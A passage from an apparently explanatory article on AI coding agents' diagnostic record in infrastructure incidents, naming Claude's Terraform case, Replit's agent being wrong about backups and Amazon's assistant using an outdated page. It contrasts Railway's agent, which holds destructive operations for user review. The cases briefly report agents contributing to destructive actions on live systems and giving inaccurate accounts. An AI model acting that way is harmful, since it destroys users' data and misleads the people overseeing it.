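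Agents have a mixed record on diagnosis in the cases above. Claude correctly told Grigorev why Terraform planned to rebuild everything, but did not recognise that the replacement state file described a live platform. Replit's agent was wrong about the backups, and Amazon's assistant relied on an outdated page. In each case the agent lacked accurate knowledge of one particular system, and general programming ability could not make up for that. These incidents took place between July 2025 and April 2026, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would do. A stronger model might check the age of a wiki page or look up the backup policy, if somebody has given it access to the right records.

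Railway's own agent has a narrower role. Abdelwahab says it can diagnose a failed deployment and propose a change to the customer's code, but holds every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. The agent therefore searches for the cause, where speed helps, while a person decides whether to take the irreversible step. That person still needs to know the system well enough to recognise when the agent is about to delete the wrong thing.
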